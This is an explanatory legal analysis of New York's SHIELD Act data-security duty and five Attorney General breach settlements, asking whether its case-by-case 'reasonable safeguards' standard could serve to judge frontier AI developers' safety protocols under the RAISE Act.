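# New York's SHIELD Act "reasonable safeguards" standard as a model for judging AI safety protocols

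## What the SHIELD Act requires and how it is enforced

The SHIELD Act (Stop Hacks and Improve Electronic Data Security Act) is New York's 2019 law on data security and breach notification. A business that holds certain kinds of personal data about New York residents must protect the data with "reasonable safeguards" and notify those residents if someone accesses it without permission. The legislature did not fix what counts as a reasonable safeguard, so the state Attorney General, the only official who can enforce the duty, works it out case by case, mostly in settlements with companies that have already had a breach.

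Companies that build the most advanced AI models face a similar gap. They test new models for dangerous abilities and put safeguards around them, but no New York statute specifies how much testing is enough or how strong the safeguards must be. Whether a method built for data breaches can be used to judge an AI developer's testing and safeguards depends on how the method works. It starts with § 899-bb of the General Business Law.

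The basic AI terms come from another New York law, the RAISE Act (Responsible AI Safety and Education Act). It takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* (2026), and its definitions are in the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026). A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model whose training took more than 10²⁶ computing operations. A frontier developer is anyone who has trained such a model or started to, and a large frontier developer is one that, with its affiliates, took in more than $500 million in the previous calendar year. Dangerous-capability testing means checking whether a model can do things that would create a catastrophic risk, such as giving expert-level help with a biological weapon or evading its developer's control. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and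 material risk that the model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than fifty people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. A frontier AI framework is the document in which a developer explains how it assesses and limits these risks, and the major developers already publish one voluntarily. The legislature's first version of the Act, in the New York State Senate print, called this document a "safety and security protocol" and required it to describe "reasonable administrative, technical, and physical cybersecurity protections". This wording is nearly the same as the SHIELD Act's, though the amended RAISE Act relies mainly on transparency duties.

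### Where the security duty came from

New York's breach notification law, in place since 2005, required companies to tell people about a breach but not to prevent one. In November 2017 Attorney General Eric Schneiderman announced a bill to add a security duty, citing the breach at the credit bureau Equifax. His office had received more than 1,300 breach notices in 2016, affecting 1.6 million New Yorkers, according to Cleary Gottlieb's *In Wake of the Equifax Breach, New York's Attorney General Proposes New* (2017).

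Businesses had a large influence on the text of the law. Johnny Evers spoke at a Senate hearing in June 2019 for the Business Council, an employers' association with over 2,400 member companies. In *Testimony to Senate Standing Committees on Consumer Protection & Internet and Technology*, Evers (2019) said the negotiations had lasted well over two years, which would mean that they began before Schneiderman went public, and counted at least four versions of the bill. The Council liked the bill's recognition of existing federal and state security rules and its bar on private lawsuits. It would have preferred a duty to notify only when an intruder had acquired data, not merely had access to it, but dropped the objection after the Attorney General's staff insisted that reports of access alone were relevant to investigations. The businesses that negotiated the law expected review after the fact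 from the start. Evers said he expected the Attorney General to look, after a breach, at which security practices, if any, the company had been following.

Governor Andrew Cuomo signed the bill on 25 July 2019, shortly after the announcement of a $650 million settlement over the Equifax breach (New York State Senate, *Governor Signs Bill Enhancing Data Breach Protections Following Equifax Settlement*, 2019). The law firm Morrison Foerster (2019) gave the effective dates as 23 October 2019 for the notification rules and 21 March 2020 for the security duty. The legislature has since amended the notification rules, but § 899-bb has not changed since March 2020, according to Public.Law's *Data security protections*, last checked in July 2026.

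### The duty and its fourteen examples

The New York State Senate's *Data security protections*, the official text, covers any person or business that "owns or licenses computerized data" that includes a New York resident's private information, regardless of the company's location or industry. A contractor that only stores data for the owner seems to fall outside this wording, but the owner is expected to bind it by contract.

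The legal definition of private information is narrower than the term suggests. It appears in the neighbouring § 899-aa, which FindLaw (2026) reproduces as of January 2026, and covers information that identifies a person combined with a sensitive item: a Social Security number, a driver's license number, an account or card number that gives access to a financial account, biometric data or, since a later amendment, medical or health insurance information. A user name or email address also counts if combined with the password or security answer. Encrypted data is excluded unless the intruder also obtained the key.

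Anyone who holds such data must "develop, implement and maintain reasonable safeguards" for its security, confidentiality and integrity, including when disposing of it. On a plain reading, a company fails this duty if it never carries out a good policy or lets a good program lapse. The wording does not require a breach, so a company with poor safeguards is in violation even if no intruder has exploited them and nobody outside the company knows.

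The section then gives examples under three headings.

| Type of safeguard | Examples in § 899-bb |
|---|---|
| Administrative | Put one or more employees in charge of coordinating the program; identify reasonably foreseeable internal and external risks; assess whether current safeguards control those risks; train and manage staff; choose service providers capable of protecting the data and bind them by contract; adjust the program when the business or the circumstances change |
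| Technical | Assess risks in network and software design; assess risks in processing, transmitting and storing information; detect, prevent and respond to attacks or system failures; regularly test and monitor key controls |
| Physical | Assess the risks of storage and disposal; detect, prevent and respond to intrusions; protect against unauthorized access during and after collection, transport and destruction; erase data within a reasonable time once the business no longer needs it |

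The fourteen items are examples of reasonable safeguards rather than a checklist of requirements, because each group opens with the word "reasonable" and the phrase "such as the following". A business that lacks one of them has not broken the law on that ground alone, provided that its safeguards are reasonable without it. A business can also have all fourteen and still fall short. For example, a company that shows its employees a ten-minute video once a year does train them, but that training may not be reasonable.

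Practitioners do not always read the list this way. In *Data Breach Liability in New York*, Brodsky and Lynn (2026) call the item on service providers a non-delegable obligation. The claim is stronger than the wording supports, because the item is one of the examples after "such as", and they acknowledge that there is little case law on the provision. Treating the item as an obligation may still be sound advice for a company that wants to avoid legal trouble.

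The examples are also nearly all about process. They call for a company to find its risks, judge its protections against them, test, and adjust. None specifies a technology or a number, such as multi-factor authentication (a second proof of identity on top of the password), a minimum password length, or a period for keeping logs. The most concrete example, on disposal, calls for erasing media so that nobody can read or reconstruct the data. An AI developer could adopt most of the administrative examples for its safety work with little editing, but how much protection is enough would be as unsettled for the developer as it is for a company with a customer database.

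### When the law deems a business compliant

Section 899-bb offers businesses two ways to be "deemed" compliant, meaning that the law treats them as having met the general duty.

One is for businesses that already answer to another set of data security rules. These can be the federal rules for financial institutions under the Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act, the federal health privacy rules under HIPAA, the cybersecurity regulation of New York's Department of Financial Services, or any other data security rules of a federal or New York agency. The business must also comply with those rules. A hospital that has fallen behind on its HIPAA obligations loses this protection, and the Attorney General can judge it under the general duty. Businesses that qualify are judged by the other rules instead of the open-ended reasonableness standard. Evers praised this provision for sparing companies several competing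 standards.

Every other business can rely on its own data security program if the program includes reasonable administrative, technical and physical safeguards. This is somewhat circular, because the law deems a company to have reasonable safeguards if its program contains reasonable safeguards. The provision does give a company a structure for its program and some idea of what an investigator will ask about, but an unregulated company's compliance still depends on the word "reasonable," which the law does not define.

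A small business's safeguards need only be appropriate to its size and complexity, the nature and scope of its activities, and the sensitivity of the personal information it collects. A business counts as small if it has fewer than fifty employees, less than $3 million in gross annual revenue in each of the last three fiscal years, or less than $5 million in total assets. Any one of these is enough, so a firm with forty employees and very large revenue would qualify.

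The section applies this sliding scale only to small businesses, but in practice it is used more widely. Brodsky and Lynn describe the safeguards duty in general as depending on the size and complexity of the business. The Attorney General used the same factors in a settlement with EyeMed, a vision benefits company whose 2020 breach exposed data on about 2.1 million people. This broader use is sensible enough, since what is reasonable depends on the business, but it comes more from the Attorney General's practice than from the section's text.

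### Penalties and who can sue

A business that fails to keep reasonable safeguards automatically violates § 349 of the General Business Law, the state's main consumer protection statute. The Attorney General does not have to show separately that the company deceived anyone, which mattered a good deal when § 349 covered only deceptive conduct. Since 17 February 2026, the statute has also banned "unfair" and "abusive" practices (Skadden, *Businesses Beware*, 2026). This change makes little difference to a case under § 899-bb, though it could matter for conduct that no data security statute covers.

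The Attorney General can ask a court for an injunction and for civil penalties under § 350-d. The penalty is at most $5,000 per violation, according to both the New York State Senate's *Civil penalty* (2023) and the text that FindLaw (2026) gives as current on 1 January 2026. A higher ceiling applies only to violations connected with a market disruption that has led the governor to declare an emergency. Failing to notify people of a breach carries a separate penalty of up to $20 per missed notice, capped at $250,000.

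Neither § 899-bb nor § 350-d defines what counts as one violation. It could be each missing safeguard or each person whose data was exposed, and the maximum penalty depends on which is counted. The EyeMed breach exposed data on roughly 98,632 New Yorkers. At $5,000 per person, the maximum penalty would have been about $493 million. EyeMed paid the state $600,000, and the settlement does not show how that amount was calculated.

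Only the New York attorney general can directly enforce the "reasonable safeguards" standard, and individuals cannot sue under § 899-bb. They can still bring other claims, such as negligence, and Brodsky and Lynn note that a plaintiff may cite a violation as evidence that the company fell below the standard of care.

### From a breach notice to an assurance of discontinuance

Cases tend to begin with a company's own report of a breach, although the Attorney General could in principle examine a company's safeguards at any time. Copeland and Okraszewski (2024), in *Four Years Strong*, describe settlements with three health care companies (US Radiology, Healthplex and Refuah), each reached after an intrusion into the company's systems. They advise other organizations to treat the settlements as a guide to sound practice.

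The New York Attorney General's *Assurance of Discontinuance* with EyeMed describes a breach that began on 24 June 2020, when an intruder logged in to an email account that EyeMed's clients used to enroll people in vision plans. EyeMed noticed on 1 July, when the account sent about 2,000 phishing emails, and blocked the intruder. A forensic firm that EyeMed hired later that month could not rule out that the intruder had copied the account's contents. EyeMed began to notify the affected people and regulators on 28 September, almost three months after the phishing emails. The law then required notice without unreasonable delay; it now also requires notice within thirty days of discovering the breach.

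A company that notifies New York residents of a breach must also tell the Attorney General when and how it is notifying them and roughly how many people are affected. The Attorney General can then investigate. In EyeMed's case, the office relied on §§ 349 and 899-bb and on § 63(12) of the Executive Law, which covers repeated or persistent fraud or illegality in business. Conduct counts as "repeated" under that section if it affects more than one person. The text in Justia's *General Duties* (2025) authorizes the Attorney General to issue subpoenas, take proof and "make a determination of the relevant facts". Investigators can therefore examine how the company ran its security before the intrusion as well as the breach notice.

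If the Attorney General concludes that the company broke the law, the office can sue. Under § 349, it must normally notify the company first and give it five business days to explain in writing why it should not be sued (McKinney's Consolidated Laws of New York, *Unfair, deceptive, or abusive acts and practices unlawful*, 2026). Instead of suing, the Attorney General can accept an assurance of discontinuance under Section 63(15) of the Executive Law from anyone who is engaging or has engaged in an unlawful practice.

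The document is a settlement, though parts of it read like a judgment. EyeMed's opens with ten numbered paragraphs of the Attorney General's findings, which describe the breach, identify the practices that fell short of § 899-bb, and conclude that the company violated the law. The company's promises about its future security and the payment follow. EyeMed neither admitted nor denied the findings, which are based partly on the office's investigation and partly on what EyeMed and its lawyers told it. The Attorney General may void the deal if any of their statements are materially false. Another clause records that there was no trial, adjudication, or finding of liability, and that the parties do not intend the document for use by third parties in other proceedings.

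An assurance still has legal force against the company that signs it. Under § 63(15), if the Attorney General later brings a civil action, evidence that the company violated the assurance is prima facie proof that it violated the underlying law, sufficient unless the company rebuts it. EyeMed, for example, promised to keep its network activity logs for at least one year. Section 899-bb sets no minimum period, so in an ordinary lawsuit the Attorney General would have to persuade a court that a shorter one was unreasonable. If EyeMed's logs were gone after six months, the Attorney General could start by proving that, and EyeMed would then have to show that it had not broken the law.

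## What the Attorney General found at EyeMed, the retailers and Illuminate Education

The failings listed in the Attorney General's settlements, and the reasons given for each, are the best guide to what "reasonable" means in § 899-bb. Five settlements from 2021 to 2025 are useful here, but they do not all rest on the same law. Those with EyeMed and the supermarket chain Wegmans rest on the SHIELD Act. Published accounts are vague or inconsistent about the legal basis of the settlements with the online retailers Zoetop and Filters Fast. The findings against Illuminate Education, which sells software to schools, rest on other New York laws, although many of the failings are similar.

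### EyeMed

The intruder in EyeMed's enrollment mailbox had access for about a week in the summer of 2020 and could read emails and attachments going back six years. According to the New York Attorney General, these contained Social Security numbers, Medicaid and Medicare numbers, health insance details, birth and marriage certificates, and information about diagnoses and treatment, though not all of the 2.1 million people had every kind of information exposed. Some of the logins came from outside the United States. The intruder was discovered because of phishing emails disguised as a request for proposals, which were meant to collect the clients' passwords too.

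The Attorney General listed four areas in which EyeMed's practices fell short of § 899-bb: authentication, passwords, logging and data retention.

EyeMed had not turned on multi-factor authentication for the mailbox, so a password alone was enough to get in. The Attorney General considered this unreasonable because anyone could reach the mailbox from a web browser and because it held so much sensitive information. EyeMed also knew the value of multi-factor authentication, since it had required it for years on its virtual private network. It had begun extending the requirement to email accounts before the attack and finished by September 2020. The Attorney General recorded this in a footnote but still counted the gap as a failing, because the change had not reached the enrollment mailbox in time. A company that is partway through fixing a weakness can evidently still be in violation, at least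 when the account it has not yet reached is one of its most sensitive.

EyeMed allowed eight-character passwords on the mailbox but required at least twelve characters for administrator accounts, which the Attorney General took as a sign that the company understood why stronger passwords mattered. The office also found that the password the intruder used was too simple for such a sensitive mailbox, and noted that EyeMed allowed six failed login attempts before locking an account, a limit it later lowered. The findings do not cover how the intruder learned the password. If an employee had typed it into a fake login page, a longer password would have made no difference, but a second factor probably would have. The Attorney General judged whether the password rules suited the account, but did not show that better rules would have kept this intruder out.

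One of the four findings concerned EyeMed's logs. EyeMed used the E3 license of Microsoft's Office 365, which kept logs for no longer than 90 days and recorded little of what a user did inside a mailbox. The forensic firm therefore could not establish which emails the intruder had opened or what the intruder had searched for. The New York Attorney General objected that the limited logging made security incidents difficult to investigate. After the attack, EyeMed moved to the E5 license, which can keep logs for up to a year and shows when someone opens an email. The finding's heading also covers monitoring, but the reasons under it all concern the logs, and the office did not separately fault EyeMed for missing a week of suspicious logins.

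Finally, some of the emails dated from 3 January 2014. The Attorney General found it unreasonable to leave personal information in the mailbox for up to six years when EyeMed could have copied it to a more secure system and deleted the older messages. The office said this was particularly unreasonable because the mailbox was weakly protected, so the finding on retention depends partly on the other three findings. Six years in a well-protected archive might have been acceptable. The office did not say how long the emails could reasonably have stayed in the mailbox.

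The list does not include EyeMed's delay in notifying people. The Attorney General concluded that EyeMed had violated §§ 349 and 899-bb of the General Business Law and § 63(12) of the Executive Law, but did not cite the notification statute, § 899-aa. Just before that conclusion, the office quoted EyeMed's online privacy policy, in which the company told customers that it followed "generally accepted industry standards" to protect their information. The quotation looks like the start of a deception claim under § 349. The Attorney General did not spell out that claim and did not need to, because the violation of § 899-bb already counted as a violation of § 349.

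The $600,000 that EyeMed paid under this settlement was the smallest of three payments over the same breach. In October 2022 it paid $4.5 million to New York's Department of Financial Services under the department's own cybersecurity regulation, according to IAPP's *New York's DFS reaches $4.5M settlement with health insurance provider* (2022). Like the Attorney General, the department objected to the missing multi-factor authentication. It also said EyeMed had not assessed its risks adequately or limited users' access. In May 2023 EyeMed settled jointly with New Jersey, Oregon, Florida and Pennsylvania for $2.5 million, and the New Jersey Attorney General (2023) described the failings as violations of state laws and HIPAA.

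The Attorney General's findings leave open whether EyeMed could have been "deemed" compliant with § 899-bb because it had to follow both HIPAA and the Department's regulation. It probably could not have been, since other regulators concluded in these other cases that it had broken both sets of rules.

### Wegmans

On 5 April 2021 a security researcher warned Wegmans that customer data was open to the public online. He got no reply, so he wrote again a week later, and Wegmans investigated, according to Data Protection Report's *More New York SHIELD Act Guidance* (2022). The company found that a storage container on Microsoft's Azure cloud service had been open since an employee or contractor set it up wrongly in January 2018. The container held a backup file with more than three million records of customers' email addresses and passwords. Wegmans then found a second container, open since November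 2018, that held names, email and mailing addresses, and values computed from driver's license numbers. It closed public access on 12 May 2021 and began to notify customers in June.

The exposure had lasted about 39 months, according to State AG Report, a news service on state attorneys general. It affected more than three million people, including over 830,000 in New York, according to JD Supra's figures from the June 2022 settlement. There was no evidence that any criminal had viewed or misused the data.

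The Attorney General faulted Wegmans in five areas, which Akin Gump's *Warning for Businesses* (2022) sets out from the assurance:

- **Access controls.** Wegmans had not configured the containers to keep the public out.
- **Asset management.** It had no inventory of the cloud systems that held personal information and had not carried out security assessments of its cloud databases. A company that does not know what it has stored in the cloud is unlikely to notice that some of it is open to everyone, which may be how the mistake survived for three years.
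- **Logging and monitoring.** It kept logs of activity on its cloud systems for only 30 days. JD Supra adds the reason given, that the lack of long-term logs made incidents difficult to investigate. It is the same objection that the office had made to EyeMed.
- **Password management.** It stored many of the passwords in an outdated form.
- **Data collection and retention.** It kept information derived from driver's licenses without a good reason.

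Companies usually store a hash of each password, a scrambled version that is hard to turn back into the original. A thief who steals the hashes can still guess passwords, hash each guess and look for a match, so a good algorithm makes each guess slow. Wegmans had used SHA-1, which has known weaknesses, and in 2016 it began replacing it with a stronger algorithm, PBKDF2. It converted each password when the customer next logged in, so customers who had not logged in since 2016 kept their old hashes. The exposed backup held over 1.8 million of those old hashes. As at EyeMed, the company had identified the problem and started to fix it, but the fix had missed the data that became exposed.

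Data Protection Report quotes the Attorney General's finding that Wegmans kept storing passwords with SHA-1 until January 2020, two months before the SHIELD Act's security duty took effect. Section 899-bb would not cover that practice alone. But the backup file with the old hashes stayed in an open container until spring 2021, more than a year after the duty began. Wegmans had misconfigured the containers in 2018 and left them open well into the period that § 899-bb covers. Because the statute requires a business to maintain its safeguards, a business can violate it by failing to correct a mistake made before the duty began.

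Wegmans had exposed only checksums of driver's license numbers, which are short values calculated from the numbers, and not the numbers themselves. The Attorney General still faulted the company, saying that checksums "are not immune from attack" and that Wegmans had no reasonable business purpose for keeping license information in any form indefinitely. Data Protection Report concluded that even good scrambling may not protect a company that had no reason to hold the data. That seems right, and it means the Attorney General was judging Wegmans' business decision to keep the data as well as the technical measures it used to protect it.

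As in EyeMed's case, the legal basis is §§ 349 and 899-bb and § 63(12) of the Executive Law, but the deception claim is clearer. Wegmans' privacy policy called the security of customers' information a "top priority" and referred to administrative, technical and physical safeguards. Akin Gump reports that the Attorney General found Wegmans' conduct deceptive given this language, separately from its violation of the SHIELD Act.

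Wegmans neither admitted nor denied the findings and paid $400,000. Akin Gump thought that such a sum "may seem draconian" for a misconfiguration, though it comes to about 48 cents for each New Yorker affected. More importantly, the firm observed that customers who bring a class action in federal court must show concrete harm, whereas the Attorney General acted without any sign of theft or misuse. Of the five cases, Wegmans comes closest to a penalty for poor safeguards alone, although the office still had a known exposure to investigate.

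### Zoetop and Filters Fast

Zoetop owned the fashion brands SHEIN and ROMWE. Attackers broke into its network in June 2018 and, according to The Fashion Law, altered the code that processed purchases to intercept credit card details. Zoetop did not notice the attack until its payment processor reported it, after a card network had found SHEIN customers' card data for sale online. Hunton's *New York Attorney General Fines E-Commerce Parent Company* (2022) records that a security firm then confirmed the attackers had taken the login details of 39 million SHEIN accounts, about 375,000 of which belonged to New Yorkers.

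Much of the Attorney General's case concerns Zoetop's response to the breach. The company contacted only some of the 6.42 million account holders who had placed an order, and advised them to change their passwords. It did not tell the holders of the other 32.5 million accounts. It also said publicly that only 6.42 million people were affected and that it had seen no evidence of stolen card data, although it had received reports suggesting that card data had been stolen.

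In June 2020 Zoetop found the passwords of ROMWE customers on the dark web, and a new investigation traced them to the 2018 attack. Zoetop had also lost the login details of more than 7 million ROMWE accounts. It reset passwords without telling customers the real reason. *Cybersecurity Awareness Month* (Copeland and Milmoe, 2022) quotes a message telling customers that they had not updated their password in more than 365 days. Zoetop did not notify ROMWE customers of the breach until 30 December 2020.

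The Attorney General also found that Zoetop had failed to keep reasonable security measures at the time of the attack. *Here Comes the Fashion (Cybersecurity) Police*, by Johnston, Falcon and Johnson, gives the details. Zoetop hashed passwords with an algorithm known to be insecure, after adding a "salt" of only two digits to each one. A salt should be long and random enough to make stolen hashes hard to attack in bulk. When a purchase failed, a misconfigured system wrote the customer's unencrypted card data into a debugging log. Zoetop did not regularly review its logs or test its network for weaknesses. It also had no comprehensive incident response plan, which the office concluded partly from its failure to warn customers and reset their passwords.

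Several of these failings violated the Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard, which card networks require merchants to follow. Copeland and Milmoe report that an investigator working under that standard had found multiple violations, even though Zoetop did not give the investigator enough access for a thorough inquiry. The Attorney General could therefore draw on an existing expert report about a technical standard that Zoetop already had to meet.

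Zoetop paid $1.9 million. Its security failings of June 2018 came a year before the governor signed the SHIELD Act, so § 899-bb could not have applied to them. State AG Report's *AG James Secures $1.9 Million Settlement with Online Retailer For Security Breach* cites only New York's consumer protection laws as the legal basis, and none of the law firms' accounts cites § 899-bb. The Act was in force by the time of the misleading password messages and late notices of 2020, but these concern what Zoetop told its customers, not how well it protected their data. The case shows which practices the Attorney General thinks unreasonable, but it is weak evidence about the SHIELD Act's security duty.

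Filters Fast sold water and air filters online. From 16 July 2019 to 10 July 2020, an attacker used a flaw in an add-on to its website to collect customers' card details during checkout. The attack affected about 324,000 customers, 16,500 of them in New York. The software's maker had issued a patch three years before the attack, but Filters Fast had never installed it, according to Hunton's *New York AG Settles with Filters Fast After Data Breach*. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency that publishes technical guidance on security, had rated the flaw "critical".

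Filters Fast also had several chances to stop the theft early. On 25 February 2020, a payment company warned it that its site was a common link between fraudulent purchases, but Filters Fast's own inquiry found too little evidence of a breach. *NY* (Dissent, 2021), a post on DataBreaches.net, describes what followed. In March the company had its server rebuilt as a precaution, but the malicious code survived. In May Mastercard reported continuing signs of a compromise and asked for an audit. The outside investigator found nothing at first and discovered the flaw only in July. In fairness to Filters Fast, the flaw was hard even for a specialist to find, but that does not excuse the missing patch, which the company could have installed at any time without knowing about the attack.

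Accounts of the legal basis for the Filters Fast settlement differ. Workplace Privacy Report's *NY Attorney General Announces Settlement After Website Data Breach* (2021) describes the case as an enforcement action under the SHIELD Act. State AG Report's *Water Filtration Retailer Settles Allegations Stemming from 2019 Data Breach* refers only to New York's consumer protection laws. The breach began before the security duty took effect on 21 March 2020, but the site remained unpatched and kept leaking card data for almost sixteen weeks after that date, so the Attorney General could have applied § 899-bb to those weeks. Both descriptions could be correct, since a company that violates § 899-bb also violates the consumer protection statute. It is safer not to count Filters Fast as a SHIELD Act precedent.

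The company agreed to pay $200,000. The Attorney General suspended half of this because of the company's finances, provided it had described them accurately.

The office did not need § 899-bb to bring cases of this kind. In 2020 it settled a lawsuit against Dunkin' over attacks on customers' accounts. Akin Gump's *NYAG Reaches Settlement with Dunkin' Over Cyberattacks* points out that the agreement does not mention the SHIELD Act, because the Attorney General had sued before the security duty took effect. A settlement with Zoom that year did not mention the Act either.

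### Illuminate Education

Illuminate's software helps schools collect and analyze information about their students. In December 2021 attackers tried five stolen access keys, which work like passwords for a cloud system, on the company's Amazon Web Services account. The fifth key, which belonged to an employee who had left years earlier, still worked and opened the part of the system that held student data. Between 28 December and 8 January the attackers copied hundreds of unencrypted database backups, according to the New York Attorney General, who investigated jointly with the state's Education Department.

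In January 2020, and again in February 2021, a security vendor warned Illuminate that many user accounts on an internal server seemed to be inactive and that many passwords never expired. The vendor rated the problem a "High risk", which it defined to mean that a malicious event was highly likely and could have severe or catastrophic effects. It recommended that Illuminate delete unneeded accounts and make users change their passwords regularly. Illuminate did not fully adopt the recommended policies until early 2022, after the breach.

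These warnings are slightly weaker evidence than they seem, because the vendor had examined Illuminate's internal, non-cloud systems and the attackers broke into its cloud account. Nobody had told Illuminate that this particular key was dangerous. But the vendor had described the same kind of weakness, old accounts left open, and a careful company would have checked for it elsewhere.

Illuminate also missed the attack while it was happening. Around 5 January 2022 it switched on GuardDuty, an Amazon tool that looks for suspicious activity, across all its accounts. It later discovered that the tool had been running in a limited form in the account under attack. GuardDuty had flagged 44 unusual events between 27 December and 2 January, all apparently connected with the intruders, and nobody at Illuminate had reviewed them. The tool had rated 42 of them "Medium", which Amazon uses for activity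 that departs from normal behavior and may indicate a compromise. Missing 44 events in a week is harder to excuse than missing a single medium alert. Staff noticed the intruders only when they began deleting files on 8 January, and then shut them out within hours.

The company at first undercounted the students affected. In spring 2022 it sent schools notices covering roughly 1.1 million current and former New York students. In 2023, under new owners, it found that the true figure was about 1.7 million, in some 750 schools, and it notified the additional schools that September. Some families therefore had no chance to learn of the theft until more than a year and a half after it happened.

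The Attorney General and the Education Department found that Illuminate had failed to maintain reasonable security in six areas:

1. Access controls: it did not close inactive accounts, change credentials regularly or limit permissions, and it wrote access keys into its source code.
2. Protection of sensitive information: it did not encrypt stored student data.
3. Monitoring: it lacked suitable systems and processes for spotting unusual activity.
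4. Vulnerability management: it did not fix high-risk weaknesses in good time.
5. Retention: it had no policy for deleting student data, and it kept the data of at least three school districts after its work for them had ended.
6. Incident response: its initial investigation did not identify all the students affected.

The New York Attorney General based these findings partly on conduct that came after the theft and so could not have contributed to it. In April 2022, three months after the attack, the vendor gave Illuminate an overall grade of A- but reported several new high-risk weaknesses. Illuminate did not enter them in its tracking system until July. The Attorney General cited this delay as a further example of poor vulnerability management.

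#### The contracts and the pledge

Illuminate had made detailed promises about security, and the Attorney General used them to show what the company should have done. Its contracts with New York school districts generally required it to keep reasonable administrative, technical and physical safeguards. Some also contained much more specific clauses, which closely match the company's failings.

| Promise in contracts with school districts | What happened |
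|---|---|
| Encrypt student data, both in transit and in storage | The stolen backups were unencrypted |
| Automatically close the accounts of employees who leave | A key belonging to a long-departed employee still worked |
| Keep credentials out of source code | Illuminate had at some point written three of the attackers' five keys into its code |
| Give each account only the access that its work requires | The former employee's key opened the system that held the student databases |
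| Fix known, material weaknesses in good time | Illuminate did not fully carry out the vendor's recommendations for about two years |
| Return or destroy data when the contract ends | Illuminate kept the data of at least three districts |

These clauses made the investigators' task much easier. People can disagree about whether a reasonable company must delete a former employee's access at once, but a company that has promised to do so automatically can hardly argue that the step is unnecessary. The quoted clauses contain nothing as specific about monitoring for attacks or counting victims accurately, so on those points the Attorney General could rely only on the general promise of reasonable safeguards and the law's requirements.

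Illuminate made a broader public commitment in 2016, when it signed the Student Privacy Pledge, a voluntary pledge written by an advocacy group, the Future of Privacy Forum. Signatories promised a comprehensive security program with safeguards "appropriate to the sensitivity of the information". Illuminate advertised its decision in a blog post, telling parents and teachers that the pledge would give them confidence in its privacy safeguards. The group removed Illuminate from the pledge in August 2022.

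The pledge added few concrete requirements, but it gave the Attorney General a public statement to compare with the company's conduct. A company can violate § 349 by deceptively promising protection that it does not provide. The contracts could support the same argument, and they are also relevant under the education regulations, which require contractors to follow the security and privacy policies of the schools they serve. The Attorney General did not bring a claim for breach of contract. The pledge is fairly directly comparable to the voluntary commitments that AI developers publish about their safeguards.

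#### Why the findings do not cite the SHIELD Act

The Attorney General and the Education Department found that Illuminate had violated Education Law § 2-d and its regulations, § 349 of the General Business Law and § 63(12) of the Executive Law. They did not cite § 899-bb, either as a basis for the investigation or among the violations. Illuminate is therefore not a SHIELD Act case, although the findings resemble those against EyeMed.

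The SHIELD Act's narrow definition of private information probably explains much of this. The New York findings list the stolen data as names, birth dates, student ID numbers, demographic and socioeconomic information, grades and test scores, and records of discipline, disability, special education and English-language learning. Much of this is highly sensitive, especially for a child, but none of it was plainly on the Act's original list. A student ID number is not the kind of government identification number the Act names.

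Disability information is the closest case. Some disability records would probably count as medical information, but the legislature added that category after the breach. The New York findings do not list medical records as such, though the records stolen in California did include medical information, according to Insurance Journal's *California Gets $3.2M Settlement From Software Company for Breached Student Data* (2025).

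Another possible obstacle is that Illuminate held the records on behalf of schools and may not have owned or licensed them. Education Law § 2-d avoids both problems because it applies directly to contractors that receive student data, whether or not the data includes a Social Security number. The Attorney General did not explain the choice of laws, so the definition is a likely but unproven explanation. The office may instead have preferred the statute with the clearer rules.

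Those clearer rules limit how far the Illuminate findings can guide other cases. Unlike § 899-bb, the education regulations require contractors to encrypt stored student data, so the investigators did not have to decide whether a reasonable company would have encrypted it. But the regulations also require "reasonable administrative, technical and physical safeguards", nearly the same phrase as in the SHIELD Act. Where the Attorney General relied on that phrase, the findings are good evidence of how the office understands it, even though they do not interpret § 899-bb itself.

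Illuminate paid New York, California and Connecticut a total of $5.1 million, according to the Connecticut Attorney General's *Attorney General Tong Enters into Settlement in First Action* (2025). New York received $1.7 million and California $3.25 million, which leaves about $150,000 for Connecticut. California and Connecticut also used their student privacy laws, each for the first time. The settlement was New York's second major enforcement action under § 2-d, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EdTech Provider Agrees to $5.1 Million Settlement with Three State Attorneys General* (2025).

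### The five cases compared

The payments follow no obvious formula. EyeMed paid New York about $6 for each New Yorker affected, Zoetop a little over $2, Illuminate $1 and Wegmans about 48 cents. Filters Fast agreed to pay the most per person, about $12, although half of that was suspended. Zoetop's false statements may help explain why it paid the largest total, but the accounts of the settlement do not show how the amount was calculated.

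The failings varied less than the payments. Weak access controls, poor monitoring and keeping data the company no longer needed each appear in more than one case. Similar failings appear beyond these five companies. Gibson Dunn's *New York Attorney General Enforcement and Policy Update* (2026) lists missing encryption, weak authentication, insufficient monitoring and late notification among the problems in the office's 2025 data security cases, which included settlements with health care companies and car insurers.

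| Case | Legal basis | Safeguards found wanting | New Yorkers affected | Payment to the Attorney General's office or the state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EyeMed (2022) | GBL §§ 899-bb and 349; Executive Law § 63(12) | Multi-factor authentication, passwords, logging, retention of old emails | 98,632 | $600,000 |
| Wegmans (2022) | GBL §§ 899-bb and 349; Executive Law § 63(12) | Access to cloud storage, password hashing, inventory and testing, logging, retention of license data | Over 830,000 | $400,000 |
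| Zoetop (2022) | Reported as consumer protection laws; the 2018 security failings predate § 899-bb | Password hashing, storage of card data, monitoring and testing, incident response | Over 800,000 | $1.9 million |
| Filters Fast (2021) | Accounts conflict: SHIELD Act or consumer protection laws; the breach continued after § 899-bb took effect | Installation of a critical patch, detection of the breach | About 16,500 | $200,000, half of it suspended |
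| Illuminate (2025) | Education Law § 2-d and its regulations; GBL § 349; Executive Law § 63(12); not § 899-bb | Access controls, encryption, monitoring, vulnerability management, retention, incident response | About 1.7 million | $1.7 million |

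## How the findings decide that a safeguard was unreasonable

In the EyeMed and Illuminate settlements, the Attorney General's office listed the company's failings and, for many of them, briefly explained what was wrong. It did not define "reasonable" or apply a formula, but similar explanations recur across the cases and amount to six informal tests. In the table, "stated" means that the office gave the point as a reason for faulting the company, and "inferred" means that it only recorded the fact, leaving readers to draw the connection.

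| Test | Example | Stated or inferred |
|---|---|---|
| The company already used the protection elsewhere | EyeMed required multi-factor authentication on its virtual private network but not on the enrollment mailbox | Stated |
| The company had a warning and did not act on it | Illuminate did not fully adopt its vendor's advice on old accounts until after the breach | Stated |
| The measure was common in the industry or in official guidance | Boston Children's Health Physicians, a pediatric health network, lacked common security policies | Stated for common measures, inferred for official guidance |
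| The data were sensitive or plentiful | EyeMed's mailbox held a large volume of sensitive information | Stated |
| Several weaknesses made each other worse | EyeMed left six years of emails in a poorly protected mailbox | Stated |
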